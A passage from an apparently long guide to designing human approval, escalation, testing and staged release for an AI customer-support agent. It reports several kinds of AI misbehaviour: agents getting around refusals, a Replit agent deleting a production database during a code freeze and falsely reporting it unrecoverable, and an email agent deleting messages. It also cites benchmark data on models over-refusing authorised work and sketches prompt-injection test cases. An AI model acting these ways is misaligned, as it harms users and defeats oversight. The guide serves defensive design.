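2. It builds the prompt from that saved record. If the assistant adds an explanation, the prompt labels it as the assistant's own.
3. When an employee approves, the application attaches the approval to the record. The approval works once and expires after, say, 30 minutes.
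4. Before the payment goes out, code compares the final call with the record and checks that nobody has refunded the order in the meantime. If anything has changed, the application asks again.

A file needs an extra check because the agent could rewrite report.csv between approval and sending. At approval, the application can store a digital fingerprint of the file's contents, a short code that changes whenever the contents do, and check that it still matches just before sending the file.

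Wang (2026) argues in *Approval Laundering* for tying an approval to the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry. But Wang finds that even when all of these match exactly, the approval doesn't cover side effects left out of the approved text. If a tool that refunds a blender also cancels its warranty, the tool's developers should state that in the prompt.

### Making clear what a refusal covers

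Agents usually look for another way to finish a task after a refusal, which is often useful. If an employee refuses a full refund because the customer has lost one small part, the assistant could reasonably propose a partial refund of $120. But if the employee refused because the claim looked dishonest, the same proposal would be an attempt to get around the decision.

An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study had a similar experience with Codex. After the interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new method respected the earlier refusals. The researchers recommend letting people specify whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach.

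The retailer could offer "Refuse this refund" and "Refuse all compensation for this order". The first would let the assistant propose something else. The second would have to create a rule in code that blocks every refund on the order, whatever the amount, until an employee lifts it. The application should also hold the assistant's replies about that order for review, because promising store credit could have much the same effect as a refund.

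The broader refusal can also block a good solution, so it shouldn't be the default. A short reason from the employee, such as "we already sent a replacement", would help the assistant avoid repeating the proposal.

### Choosing someone who can refuse

The reviewer has to understand the evidence and be able to see it. Someone who handles returns will know that a replacement and a refund rarely go together, while a software engineer on call might not. If the permission rules hide the delivery record from the reviewer, the prompt should go to somebody else.

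Reviewers need time as much as they need knowledge. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours left before a deadline, they would test the result without reading anything. At three minutes each, the retailer's 30 large refunds take 90 minutes a day to review, which is easy to fit in if they arrive evenly. If 20 of them arrive in the hour after lunch, a single employee would need the whole hour to clear them.

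How the retailer measures its staff can also discourage refusals. Approving the blender refund takes one click and ends the conversation, while refusing it means writing to an unhappy customer. An employee judged by cases closed per hour has a good reason to approve. The retailer should count a justified refusal as completed work and allow time for writing to the customer. If nobody answers a prompt, the refund should stay pending.

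### The blender prompt, rewritten

With these changes, the employee could see something like this:

| Part of the prompt | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| Request and policy | The customer wrote: "My blender arrived broken. I'd like my money back." Our policy allows a full refund for damage reported within 30 days. The blender arrived 12 days ago. |
| Exact action | Refund $240.00 for the blender to the card used for the purchase. |
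| Consequence | We sent a replacement blender yesterday. With this refund, the customer would have both the new blender and the money. **Open shipping record** |
| Can we undo it? | Only if the customer returns the money. |
| Missing evidence | The customer hasn't sent a photo. |
| Choices | **Approve $240 once** / **Ask for more information** / **Refuse this refund** / **Refuse all compensation for this order** |

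The new prompt takes longer to read, but most of it is the same for every refund, so staff will soon know where to look. The consequence line changes the most, and the application should highlight it when it contains something unusual. The application can fill in most of the prompt from its own records. It copies the customer's message word for word because the assistant's summary could leave out an important detail or repeat an injected instruction as fact.

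The prompt doesn't recommend an answer because the right decision depends on something the records don't contain. The customer may have decided to send the replacement back unopened, in which case the refund is fair. The employee can ask the customer before approving it. If the retailer had a firm rule against giving both a replacement and a refund, code should block the payment without asking for approval.

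## Deciding when the system must hand over to a person

When an employee approves the $240 blender refund, the assistant issues it and continues the conversation. But if the customer adds that the cracked kettle gave their son an electric shock, approving or rejecting a payment isn't enough. A person has to take over the conversation, ask about the injury and perhaps stop sales of the kettle. This is escalation, which means handing a case to a person because the system should not or cannot continue alone.

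The assistant can also hand over a single judgment. An employee might decide whether a photo shows damage from delivery or from misuse, and the assistant could then finish the refund. In both kinds of handover, the person works out the answer instead of accepting or rejecting one the assistant proposed.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines escalation and approval in one rule, under which an agent should escalate if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a spending limit. The retailer should separate escalation from approval. Irreversibility and cost are reasons to have someone approve a particular action, but a low chance of success usually affects the whole case, and approving the next step won't fix it.

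### Triggers and how they misfire

| Trigger | How software can detect it | How it misfires |
|---|---|---|
| The request is out of scope | A model sorts each message into the listed actions or "none of these" | Routine requests in unusual wording go to staff. If the model sorts only the first message, it misses a delivery question that turns into a legal complaint |
| Sources conflict | Code compares fixed fields, such as delivery dates, and a model flags contradictory passages | An outdated policy page causes needless handovers. If the search finds only one of two conflicting passages, nothing happens |
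| Confidence is low | Code compares a confidence score with a threshold | Confident mistakes get through |
| The assistant keeps failing | Code counts errors, blocked calls and repeated questions | An outage at the payment provider sends every refund to staff at once |
| There are signs of danger | A word list and a model look for injuries, threats and self-harm | "This kettle is killing me" sets it off, but "my hand still tingles" may not |
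| The customer asks for a person | The application offers a button, and a model looks for requests in the text | Some customers press the button out of habit. The model may miss "can somebody look at this?" |

A missed injury is far worse than a false alarm, so the danger trigger should be sensitive. If it flags 20 messages a day and only two describe real injuries, staff spend about 2.4 hours on the other 18, at eight minutes each, which seems acceptable.

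The retailer should also readily transfer customers who ask for a person. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers, and 87% called it essential that companies using generative AI offer a way to reach a human agent. The survey doesn't show how many would use that option. The assistant can reasonably ask for an order number first, but it shouldn't make the customer argue for a transfer.

Sometimes the problem is missing information. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, has the model report separately whether it lacks evidence and whether the policy has a gap. Another model uses these flags, along with other signals, to estimate whether the answer is right. Separate flags would help the retailer decide whom to ask, because a customer can supply a missing photo but only a manager can fill a gap in the returns policy.

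### Counting failures

The auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code falls back to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

The two limits catch different problems. Three blocks in a row suggest that the agent is stuck on one obstacle. An agent that does something harmless after every second block might never reach three in a row, but if it keeps trying, it will eventually reach 20 in total. Ordinary code can count the blocks without an estimate of the model's confidence.

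The fallback returns only individual actions to the user, who still has to notice that the whole task may have gone wrong. The prompt should therefore show the reason it appeared and list the blocked actions.

The retailer could hand the whole case to staff after two failed attempts at the same problem or five in one conversation. This rule needs an exception for outages, because staff can't issue refunds either when the payment provider is down. In that case, the application should pause refunds and tell customers when to expect them.

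### Why stated confidence needs calibration

A model's confidence is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% are right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, turn a calibrated score into a trigger with the same kind of cost comparison as the refund threshold. If a handover costs $c_\ell$ in staff time and a wrong answer costs $c_w$, the cheapest policy is to hand over whenever the chance of being right is below

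$$\tau = 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

If staff time costs a retailer $30 an hour, an eight-minute handover costs $4. If a wrong answer costs $40 on average, the system should hand over any case where its confidence in its answer is below 90%, because the expected cost of an error is then more than $4. The system would hand over too few cases if its model were overconfident and too many if it were underconfident.

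Models can be severely overconfident about their work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then had the same models estimate how likely the finished work was to be correct. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of the work succeeded. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have replaced all three, and the gap may be smaller on easier work such as returns questions.

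The retailer can correct the score using past cases. Suppose the assistant gave 500 answers with 95% confidence and staff find that 400 of them, or 80%, were right. Code can then treat a stated 95% as 80%. But all 500 answers would fall below the threshold, so staff would receive the 400 right ones along with the 100 wrong ones. Recalibration makes the score accurate on average, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score.

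Recalibrating GPT-5.2-Codex cut the average gap between its confidence and its actual success rate from 42 percentage points to 1. But in a random pair of one success and one failure, the success had the higher confidence score only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude's confidence fell during 97% of tasks, but it fell about as much in successes as in failures, so the drop did little to distinguish them.

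Some scores instead signal too much doubt. In *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026), a raw score made nearly every case look doubtful, whether or not the case had succeeded.

Leaving the decision to the model adds another unknown, because models differ widely in when they hand over. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals, along with a hint and the hint's accuracy. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the hint was about 53% accurate, while the related GPT-5-nano escalated half the time when it was 91% accurate. Stating the costs and allowing more reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's share of cost-optimal decisions from 65% to 87%. It is still safer for code to apply the threshold to a calibrated score and for the team to recalibrate whenever it changes models, since a routine upgrade could otherwise double the number of cases sent to staff.

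Training can improve the score itself. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded an agent when its confidence at each step matched the eventual outcome. This reduced the average gap between confidence and outcome from 42 points to under 12. From the first step, the trained agent's confidence showed which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task. For now, the retailer should probably use confidence to route requests at the start, and rely on counters and code checks to catch later mistakes.

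### What the handover should include

The trigger should determine who receives the case. Reports of injury go to the person responsible for product safety, and gaps in the returns policy go to a manager. Suspected fraud goes to an employee authorized to close or reopen accounts. Most other cases can go to the returns team. Each route needs a named backup.

The record should let that person continue without asking the customer to start again. For the kettle, it would contain:

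- the customer's own words, including the report of the shock
- the reason for the handover
- the order record and the policy passages the assistant used
- every action the assistant took or attempted, with the result
- anything it promised the customer
- what is still missing, such as a photo or the child's condition.

If the assistant adds a summary, the application should label it, as in an approval prompt.

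Until someone responds, code should block refunds and account changes related to the case. The block has to cover the order or account, or the customer could open a new chat and get a different answer. The assistant can still collect photos, give the expected wait and answer an unrelated delivery question. It should also respond to the shock report immediately with a safety message that staff wrote in advance, telling the customer to unplug the kettle and seek medical help if anyone is hurt.

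*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that an agent can pause a long task, notify someone by email or chat, and resume once they approve. The retailer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. An unanswered injury report might go to the on-call manager after five minutes and to a second manager after ten. An ordinary returns question can wait until the next working day, as long as the customer knows about the wait.

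The system should never treat a reviewer's silence as approval, but waiting for a reply can also do harm. If a customer reports at 2 a.m. that someone has taken over their account, the application should freeze purchases and email changes straight away. Staff can lift the freeze in the morning if the report was mistaken.

### Late handovers at Taobao

Alibaba tested handovers on its Taobao shopping platform in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes the experiment, which randomly assigned 302 customer-service workers to supervise an AI agent handling standard requests, while 345 others handled all their chats themselves. Software monitored the agent's chats for requests it couldn't handle and for signs of frustration, and could pass a chat to the worker for either reason. The worker could also step in unprompted.

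The researchers matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that a person had handled from the start.

| Type of handover | Share of the agent's chats | Time taken | Customers who came back with the same problem | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a request beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | About a fifth longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected frustration | 8.6% | At least 40% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
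| The worker stepped in | 12.3% | About a tenth longer | 3.2 points fewer, though this may be chance | 0.52 lower |
| None | 35.0% | Much shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

The frustration alerts tended to come late in the chat. Workers who took over after an alert wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other handovers, possibly because they thought they had already lost the customer. Workers who stepped in on their own usually did so earlier.

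Earlier handovers probably help, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Alibaba randomly assigned the workers, not the types of handover, and the customers who became angry may have started with worse problems. Matching on the issue and the tone of the first message can't rule this out. Customers also rated only a minority of chats.

The retailer could make its frustration trigger more sensitive and let staff watch live conversations. It should track ratings as well as repeat contacts, because customers whose chats stayed with the agent gave much lower ratings even though they came back no more often.

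### Staffing the queue

Suppose 6% of the retailer's 2,000 daily requests go to staff and each takes eight minutes:

$$2{,}000 \times 0.06 \times 8 = 960 \text{ minutes} = 16 \text{ hours}$$

If the share rises to 10%, the work takes about 27 hours. Approving large refunds adds another 90 minutes in either case.

Eight minutes is plausible, since the average Taobao chat lasted 462 seconds. The 6% is much less certain. Almost two-thirds of the Taobao agent's chats ended in a handover, even though Alibaba gave it only standard requests. Current models should do better, but the retailer needs to measure its own handover rate before it plans shifts.

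Two people working eight-hour shifts could cover sixteen hours of work only with no time to catch up after a busy spell. With three people and 120 cases arriving at random over the shift, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of under four minutes. At a 10% handover rate, those three people receive 200 cases and can finish only 180. By closing time, 20 customers are waiting, and a new one would wait about 53 minutes.

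An overloaded queue weakens the safeguard. A report of an electric shock may wait behind 15 questions about parcels. To save time, staff may stop asking for photos. A manager may lower the confidence threshold to shorten the queue, so the assistant keeps more of the cases it is likely to get wrong.

Lowering the threshold can even look sensible on paper. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) includes the helper's reliability in the calculation. Leaving out the cost of the agent's remaining work, the threshold becomes

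$$\tau = q - \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

where $q$ is the chance that the helper gets the case right, $\gamma$ is the cost of asking and $L$ is the loss from an error. With the retailer's $4 and $40, staff who are right 95% of the time give a threshold of 85%. If rushing reduces their accuracy to 80%, the threshold falls to 70%. As with a weak reviewer of refunds, following the formula alone would leave customers worse off.

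The retailer should instead put danger reports in a separate queue and have extra people on call. When the ordinary queue gets too long, the application can tell customers honestly how long they will wait and offer to email them. Staff should also look for avoidable handovers. If an outdated policy page causes 30 handovers a day, correcting it saves four hours of work each day.

### Graded alerts at Penda Health

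Alerts can cause the same fatigue as approval prompts. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, faced this problem with AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' decisions during patient visits. The clinician is already in charge of the case, so the design problem is deciding when the tool should interrupt.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that Penda and OpenAI developed and studied. An earlier version gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button, which they did in about 60% of visits. The new version ran GPT-4o in the background whenever a clinician finished a section of the patient's record. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell marked advice that the clinician could open or ignore. A red alert appeared as a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge, though they could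 still keep their original decision.

Penda adjusted the alerts by changing the model's instructions and examples. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, triggered a red alert because the diagnosis depends on them. Incomplete medical histories triggered too many alerts, so Penda relaxed that rule. It also fixed a fault in which acknowledging one red alert could set off another.

Penda also had to adjust the timing of its checks. At first, it tried checking a visit only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

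The study covered 39,849 visits, with about half of the clinicians at each clinic randomly assigned to use the tool. Independent physicians, who didn't know which visits involved the tool, reviewed a sample of 5,666. Clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The reduction in treatment errors amounts to one fewer for about every 14 visits.

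The alerts had much less effect before Penda persuaded clinicians to act on them. During the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could have been chance. At first, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the comparison group, where the tool ran but clinicians couldn't see its alerts. The share fell to 20% after Penda coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues.

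A green alert did not guarantee a correct decision. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 21% of visits where the final diagnosis alert was green, compared with 35% where it was yellow and 46% where it was red. Visits also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians judged written records, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes. The study found no significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards.

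In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a later randomised trial of whether patients did better when clinicians had the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. They designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Reviewers again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly with the tool.

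The trial also examined 1,000 pieces of advice from red alerts. Experts judged 92% of them fully or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28.4% of cases. Michigan Public (2026) reports a case where an alert helped. A clinician credited the tool with leading her to find an infant's heart defect.

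Following every alert would also be risky. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 records from Penda's 2024 version and found harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Of those recommendations, 67 ended up in the final notes. Penda's own audit of 100 cases from an early version had found no unsafe advice. That result would have been extremely unlikely if the true rate were 7.8%, so the two reviews probably applied different standards or covered versions that behaved differently.

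## Testing the limits, releasing in stages and widening permissions

Penda Health discovered many of its alert problems after clinicians started using the tool. The retailer can find some of its own mistakes before release by writing down what should happen in each situation and checking that it does.

### A table of expected outcomes

Each test names a signed-in user, something that user attempts, and the result the team expects.

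| Signed-in user | Attempt | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The customer with the cracked kettle | Asks for a refund on the kettle | One payment of $48 to the original card |
| The same customer | Asks for a refund on the $240 blender | No payment until an employee approves it |
| The same customer | Types another person's order number | No details of that order reach the model |
| The same customer | Attaches a receipt whose tiny print requests $900 | No payment beyond the $48 |
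| A support employee | Asks what a supplier charges for kettles | No supplier contract reaches the model |
| An employee who left the fraud team this morning | Searches for fraud cases | No fraud file reaches the model |

Six kinds of user and 20 groups of documents make 120 combinations, which a program can check every night. It should look at the text the model received and at the payment provider's test account, since a payment may have gone out even if the model's reply is an apology.

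A test can also pass for the wrong reason. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents respect authorisation, used a model to classify 500 correct refusals. By that classification, 71.8% cited the missing authorisation, 10% rested on something unrelated, such as a claim that a file didn't exist, and the rest were unclear. If the retailer's model refuses the $900 refund, the team still doesn't know whether the code behind the model works. The team should also send forbidden calls straight to the refund tool, without the model. These could include a refund of $100.01 without approval, nine refunds of $95, two refunds at the same instant, and a $420 call that carries an approval for $240.

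To test retrieval, the team should plant marked documents containing invented facts, such as a payroll file about a manager who doesn't exist. Testers without payroll access ask questions that the file would answer, then search for the manager's name in the model's inputs, the replies, the cache and any saved notes. A name is more likely than a code word to appear in the model's summary of the file. The team should also check that someone in payroll can find the file, because otherwise a broken search would pass the test.

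Tests reveal more when they use pairs of cases that differ in one respect, such as a refund request on day 29 and the same request on day 31. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios, most of them in such pairs. A crude rule that looked for certain phrases and risky words agreed with human labels more often than eight of the ten models, but its decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, to show that a high agreement score can hide a failure to respond to the differences within pairs.

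The team also has to test the finished assistant, because a model's judgment of a described action is a poor predictor of what it will do. In Pochampally's tests, every model stopped to ask the user less often when carrying out a task with simulated tools than when judging a description of the action. One model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Three models tested on explicit written rules followed them almost perfectly, so most of the testing effort should go to ambiguous requests.

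### Planted approval requests

The employees who approve refunds are part of the system, so the team should measure their accuracy too. The application can add invented requests to their queue, as Anthropic did with its testers, and discard the answers so that no refund is paid. Some of the invented requests must be valid, because otherwise an employee who refused everything would get a perfect score.

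Suppose the team plants 30 wrong refunds over two months and staff catch 22. That is 73%, close to the 75% used to set the $100 threshold, but the true rate could be from 54% to 88%. Planting more would narrow the range, but 30 already doubles the usual number of wrong refunds, which may make staff warier. The retailer should tell employees that it plants requests, and use the results to fix prompts and workloads before it blames anyone.

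### Measures that work in pairs

The team needs five measures: forbidden actions executed, legitimate tasks completed, legitimate requests wrongly refused, approval prompts per task, and restricted documents exposed. In an example with invented results, the team compares four designs on 100 legitimate refunds, 100 forbidden ones and 50 searches for restricted documents.

| Design | Forbidden actions executed | Legitimate tasks completed | Wrong refusals | Prompts per legitimate task | Documents exposed |
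|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Allow everything | 100 | 97 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Ask staff about every refund | 25 | 94 | 3 | 1.00 | 50 |
| The retailer's planned limits | 2 | 93 | 4 | 0.15 | 0 |

The design that refuses everything has perfect results in three columns. If the team reported only the share of correct outcomes, it would score 60% (150 out of 250). Asking staff about every refund doesn't protect the documents, because the assistant has already read them. In the last three designs, the assistant also fails three tasks through ordinary mistakes, such as misreading an order number. The team should count those separately from wrong refusals, since looser limits wouldn't fix them.

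*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) reports the same kind of baseline for its test of 106 workplace decisions. A check that stops every action scores 47.2%, and one that stops nothing scores 52.8%. Across 30 model settings, models wrongly stopped 28.1% of authorised actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of those they should have stopped. In one case, models in all 30 settings stopped a credit-limit increase even though the evidence included signed fairness checks. The exact rates depend on who labels the cases, but the imbalance was even larger under the majority view of three other raters. The models only judged descriptions, though, and given Pochampally's results, they might stop less often once they had tools.

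Models that reliably block dangerous work can fail at most legitimate work that resembles it. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on matched versions of the same tasks, including authorised work that looks risky and unauthorised work that looks routine. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the unauthorised actions but completed only 28.7% of the risky-looking authorised tasks. An open model altered to refuse less completed 90.2% of those tasks but blocked only 66.4% of the unauthorised actions. The surrounding software also made a difference, with GPT-5.5 completing 28.1% of the authorised tasks in Codex and 36.6% in OpenClaw. The researchers derived every task from a harmful one, so ordinary refunds should cause fewer refusals. Email changes and account closures are closer to the tested tasks.

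Completed tasks can also hide violations. *μ-Bench* (2026) tests voice agents that several people use together. When it counted only tasks completed without an unauthorised call, the scores of the four agents that could use tools fell by 11 to 24 percentage points.

Blocked attempts should be counted separately. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for groups of agents, counts an unauthorised action as attempted when an agent issues the call and as executed when the call takes effect. It also records a near miss when an agent has lost a restriction but hasn't yet broken it. Summer Yue's email agent would have counted as a near miss after it lost the instruction and before it deleted the first message. A rise in attempts or near misses is a warning even if the code blocks every unauthorised call.

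### What a clean test proves

Suppose the assistant passes 300 tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no failures. One failure in 3,000 raises it to roughly 0.16%.

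*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of requests to estimate failures in use. At 2,000 requests a day, a rate of 0.1% still means two failures. That may be tolerable if the failures are clumsy replies, but not if two customers receive someone else's address. The true rate could be far below the bound, but the test can't show that.

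The same problem arises in medicine when a drug appears to have no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm, how many patients it followed and for how long. If a retailer searches only the assistant's replies for leaked documents, its test isn't very thorough.

The calculation also assumes independent trials, so sending the kettle message 300 times mostly tests how the system handles that one message. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found this problem in AI companies' safety results. Some count repeated attempts at a single task, and others report 0% without giving the number of trials. The retailer should draw its cases at random from past requests. Even then, the bound applies only to similar requests, and an attacker will search for the rare message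 that causes a failure.

Repeating a case still helps measure consistency. When Serdar and Mertayak ran each case five times on DeepSeek V4 Pro without reasoning, the majority answer was right in 93.4% of cases, but all five answers were right in only 79.2%.

Limits in ordinary code need far fewer trials. To check the $100 threshold, the team can try $99.99, $100.00 and $100.01, plus odd inputs such as negative amounts, and use large samples for whatever depends on the model. After fixing a failure, the team needs to test with new cases, because the fix may work only for the cases that prompted it.

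### Four stages of release

Tests on past requests can't show how customers will respond to the assistant, so the retailer should widen its permissions gradually. For small refunds, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | What the assistant does | Condition for moving up | Reason to move back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Records what it would do while staff handle the real requests | 3,000 varied requests with no restricted document exposed and no forbidden call that the code would allow | Does not apply |
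| Draft | Prepares replies and refunds that staff send themselves | Staff correct a fact in fewer than 5% of drafts | A draft contains another customer's data |
| Act with approval | Issues each refund after an employee approves it | The 95% upper bound on wrong proposals is below 3% | A payment differs from what the employee approved |
| Act alone under a cap | Issues refunds up to $100 without approval | The team may raise the daily cap after another clean month | A payment breaks a firm rule, or more than 5 in a weekly sample of 100 are wrong |

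Twenty wrong proposals in 1,000 would just meet the 3% condition, and 1,000 small refunds take about six days to arrive. Two employees should check each proposal independently, since a single reviewer would miss about a quarter of the errors. Errors may also go unnoticed at the draft stage if staff in a hurry send drafts without reading them, which would make the correction rate look better than it is.

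In the last stage, the retailer could start with a daily cap of $2,000, enough for about 50 small refunds, before raising it to the planned $10,000. It should choose the customers at random, because taking the first 50 refunds each day would mostly test morning requests. If the true error rate is 2%, the weekly sample will trigger a false alarm about once a year, which is acceptable for a check that can detect a real decline.

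Each kind of action should move through the stages separately. The retailer gets 3,000 refund requests in 15 days, but 3,000 email changes would take 60 days and 3,000 account closures would take 300. Reviewing ten closures a day costs only $15, so the retailer may never have a good reason to automate them.

If the team compares several limits, such as $25, $50 and $100, and picks the highest one that looks safe, that limit may have passed by luck. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a method that tests all the candidates together on cases that experts have checked. It selects the rule that automates the most work while keeping the error rate among released answers below a ceiling. The team sets both the ceiling and the acceptable chance that the chosen rule exceeds it. The checked cases have to match what the rule would release, so good results on $20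 refunds can't justify a $100 limit.

Some engineering teams already widen an AI agent's autonomy for some kinds of action and not others. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes engineers at Nuro and Garner Health who let Claude Code's auto mode handle most of their work but still approve messages to other people themselves. An engineer at Gusto goes back to checking every call when a session touches live infrastructure. Garner's engineering manager said that letting everyone build their own workflows without usage records would be "very dangerous". Anthropic selected and published these accounts, so they show what some customers do but are weak evidence that these practices are safe.

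When a team introduces a new model, tool or set of instructions, it should return the affected actions to testing. Microsoft recommends requiring re-approval whenever a workflow changes materially, and regularly removing unneeded permissions. Staff also need a quick way to move an action back to an earlier stage. For example, a duty manager should be able to return refunds to the approval stage with one switch, without waiting for an engineer.

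### What the log must hold

When something goes wrong, an employee who wasn't there has to work out what happened and undo it.

| Question | Log entry for the kettle refund |
|---|---|
| Who acted, and for whom? | The support assistant, for the signed-in customer |
| With what access? | The refund role, restricted to this order and $48 |
| Who or what allowed it? | The rule for refunds up to $100 and the automated reviewer, with the version of each |
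| What did the assistant rely on? | The customer's message, the order record and the current returns policy |
| What happened? | The exact tool call, the time and the payment provider's confirmation |
| What would reversing it take? | The payment reference and the order's status before the refund |
| Which records belong together? | One case number shared by the message, the tool call and the payment |

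Microsoft's list of fields covers the identity, role, scope, resource, action, user, time and linking numbers. Undoing an action also requires a record of the earlier state. To reverse a wrong email change, for example, staff need the old address and a list of what happened on the account afterwards. Microsoft also warns that a log of only the model's responses is useless for an investigation, because it leaves out the tool calls and authorisation decisions.

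The application should write the log somewhere the assistant can't edit. The log will contain personal data, so the retailer has to restrict who can read it and decide when to delete it. Where possible, the log can store a reference to a document instead of another copy. To check whether the log is good enough, someone could pick an action at random each month and ask an employee who didn't handle it to reconstruct it and then reverse it in the test environment.

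### Adding limits late at Replit

In July 2025, an AI agent on Replit, a platform where people build apps by describing them, deleted an app's production database, which held its live data. Jason Lemkin was building the app for SaaStr, a community for software companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. According to SaaStr, the agent had already received eleven warnings in capital letters.

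Replit was using the same database for previews, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. The app was a demonstration with real data, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. The agent also reported that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin then did, so an agent's own account can't replace a log.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had worked through the weekend to start separating development databases from production ones, The Stack reports. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* dates the launch of this separation to 21 July, three days after Lemkin posted about the deletion. It began as a test version for new apps. Developers initially had to move database changes into production by hand, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit's release notes, *August 1, 2025*, list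 a clearer display of the two databases and give the agent access to Replit's documentation. That access might have prevented the false report about recovery.

Separating the development and production databases created more work. Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* explains that Replit needed software to compare the two databases whenever someone published an app, generate the necessary changes and try them on a temporary copy. This process didn't suit everyone. In *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a user who deliberately kept 84 tables in development and 71 in production asked whether clicking "Submit" would alter the live database despite a setting meant to prevent it.

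Moving older apps took much longer than launching the feature. Some apps copied from other apps still shared a database with the original. Replit set 8 June 2026 as the shutdown date for those databases, almost eleven months after the first launch. Owners had to give each affected app its own production database before then or risk downtime and permanent data loss. Some had to export their data, import it again and republish the app. Replit advised a maintenance window for apps still in use.

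Under the current design, the agent can't modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. Structural changes it makes in development, such as removing a column, can still reach production when the user publishes. Replit flags changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves, so a user who approves carelessly could still lose data. SaaStr also doubted that the planned chat-only mode would enforce a code freeze.

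The case is good evidence that an enforced separation between databases would have prevented this deletion, since repeated instructions didn't. It is weaker evidence that building limits in early costs less overall. Replit would have needed software to move changes between databases even if it had separated them from the start. Waiting led to deleted data, a rushed launch and the migration of existing apps, but Replit hasn't published what these cost. A single database was also simpler for beginners and may have helped the product grow. The case became famous because it went wrong, and there is no comparison with a similar platform that started with two databases.

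The launch was fast either because the basic limit was easy to add late or because Replit was already working on it. The slow part was moving apps that people depended on, and nobody depends on the retailer's assistant before its release.

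## What is known about effects on adoption and trust

After release, the retailer's support staff can use the assistant, ignore it or look for ways around its limits. The team wants to know beforehand whether limits make people more willing to rely on an AI system or mostly annoy them. There is evidence for both, and some of the disagreement comes from treating four different outcomes as one.

| Outcome | What it means for the retailer | How to measure it |
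|---|---|---|
| Willingness to start | Staff try the assistant | The share who use it in the first week |
| Continued use | Staff keep using it, with its limits switched on | The share who still do so after three months |
| Stated trust | Staff report that they trust it or feel in control | A survey |
| Warranted trust | Staff rely on it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong | The share of correct proposals they accept, compared with the share of wrong ones |

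An employee who approves every refund without reading it could score well on the first three and would fail the fourth.

### Control and the willingness to start

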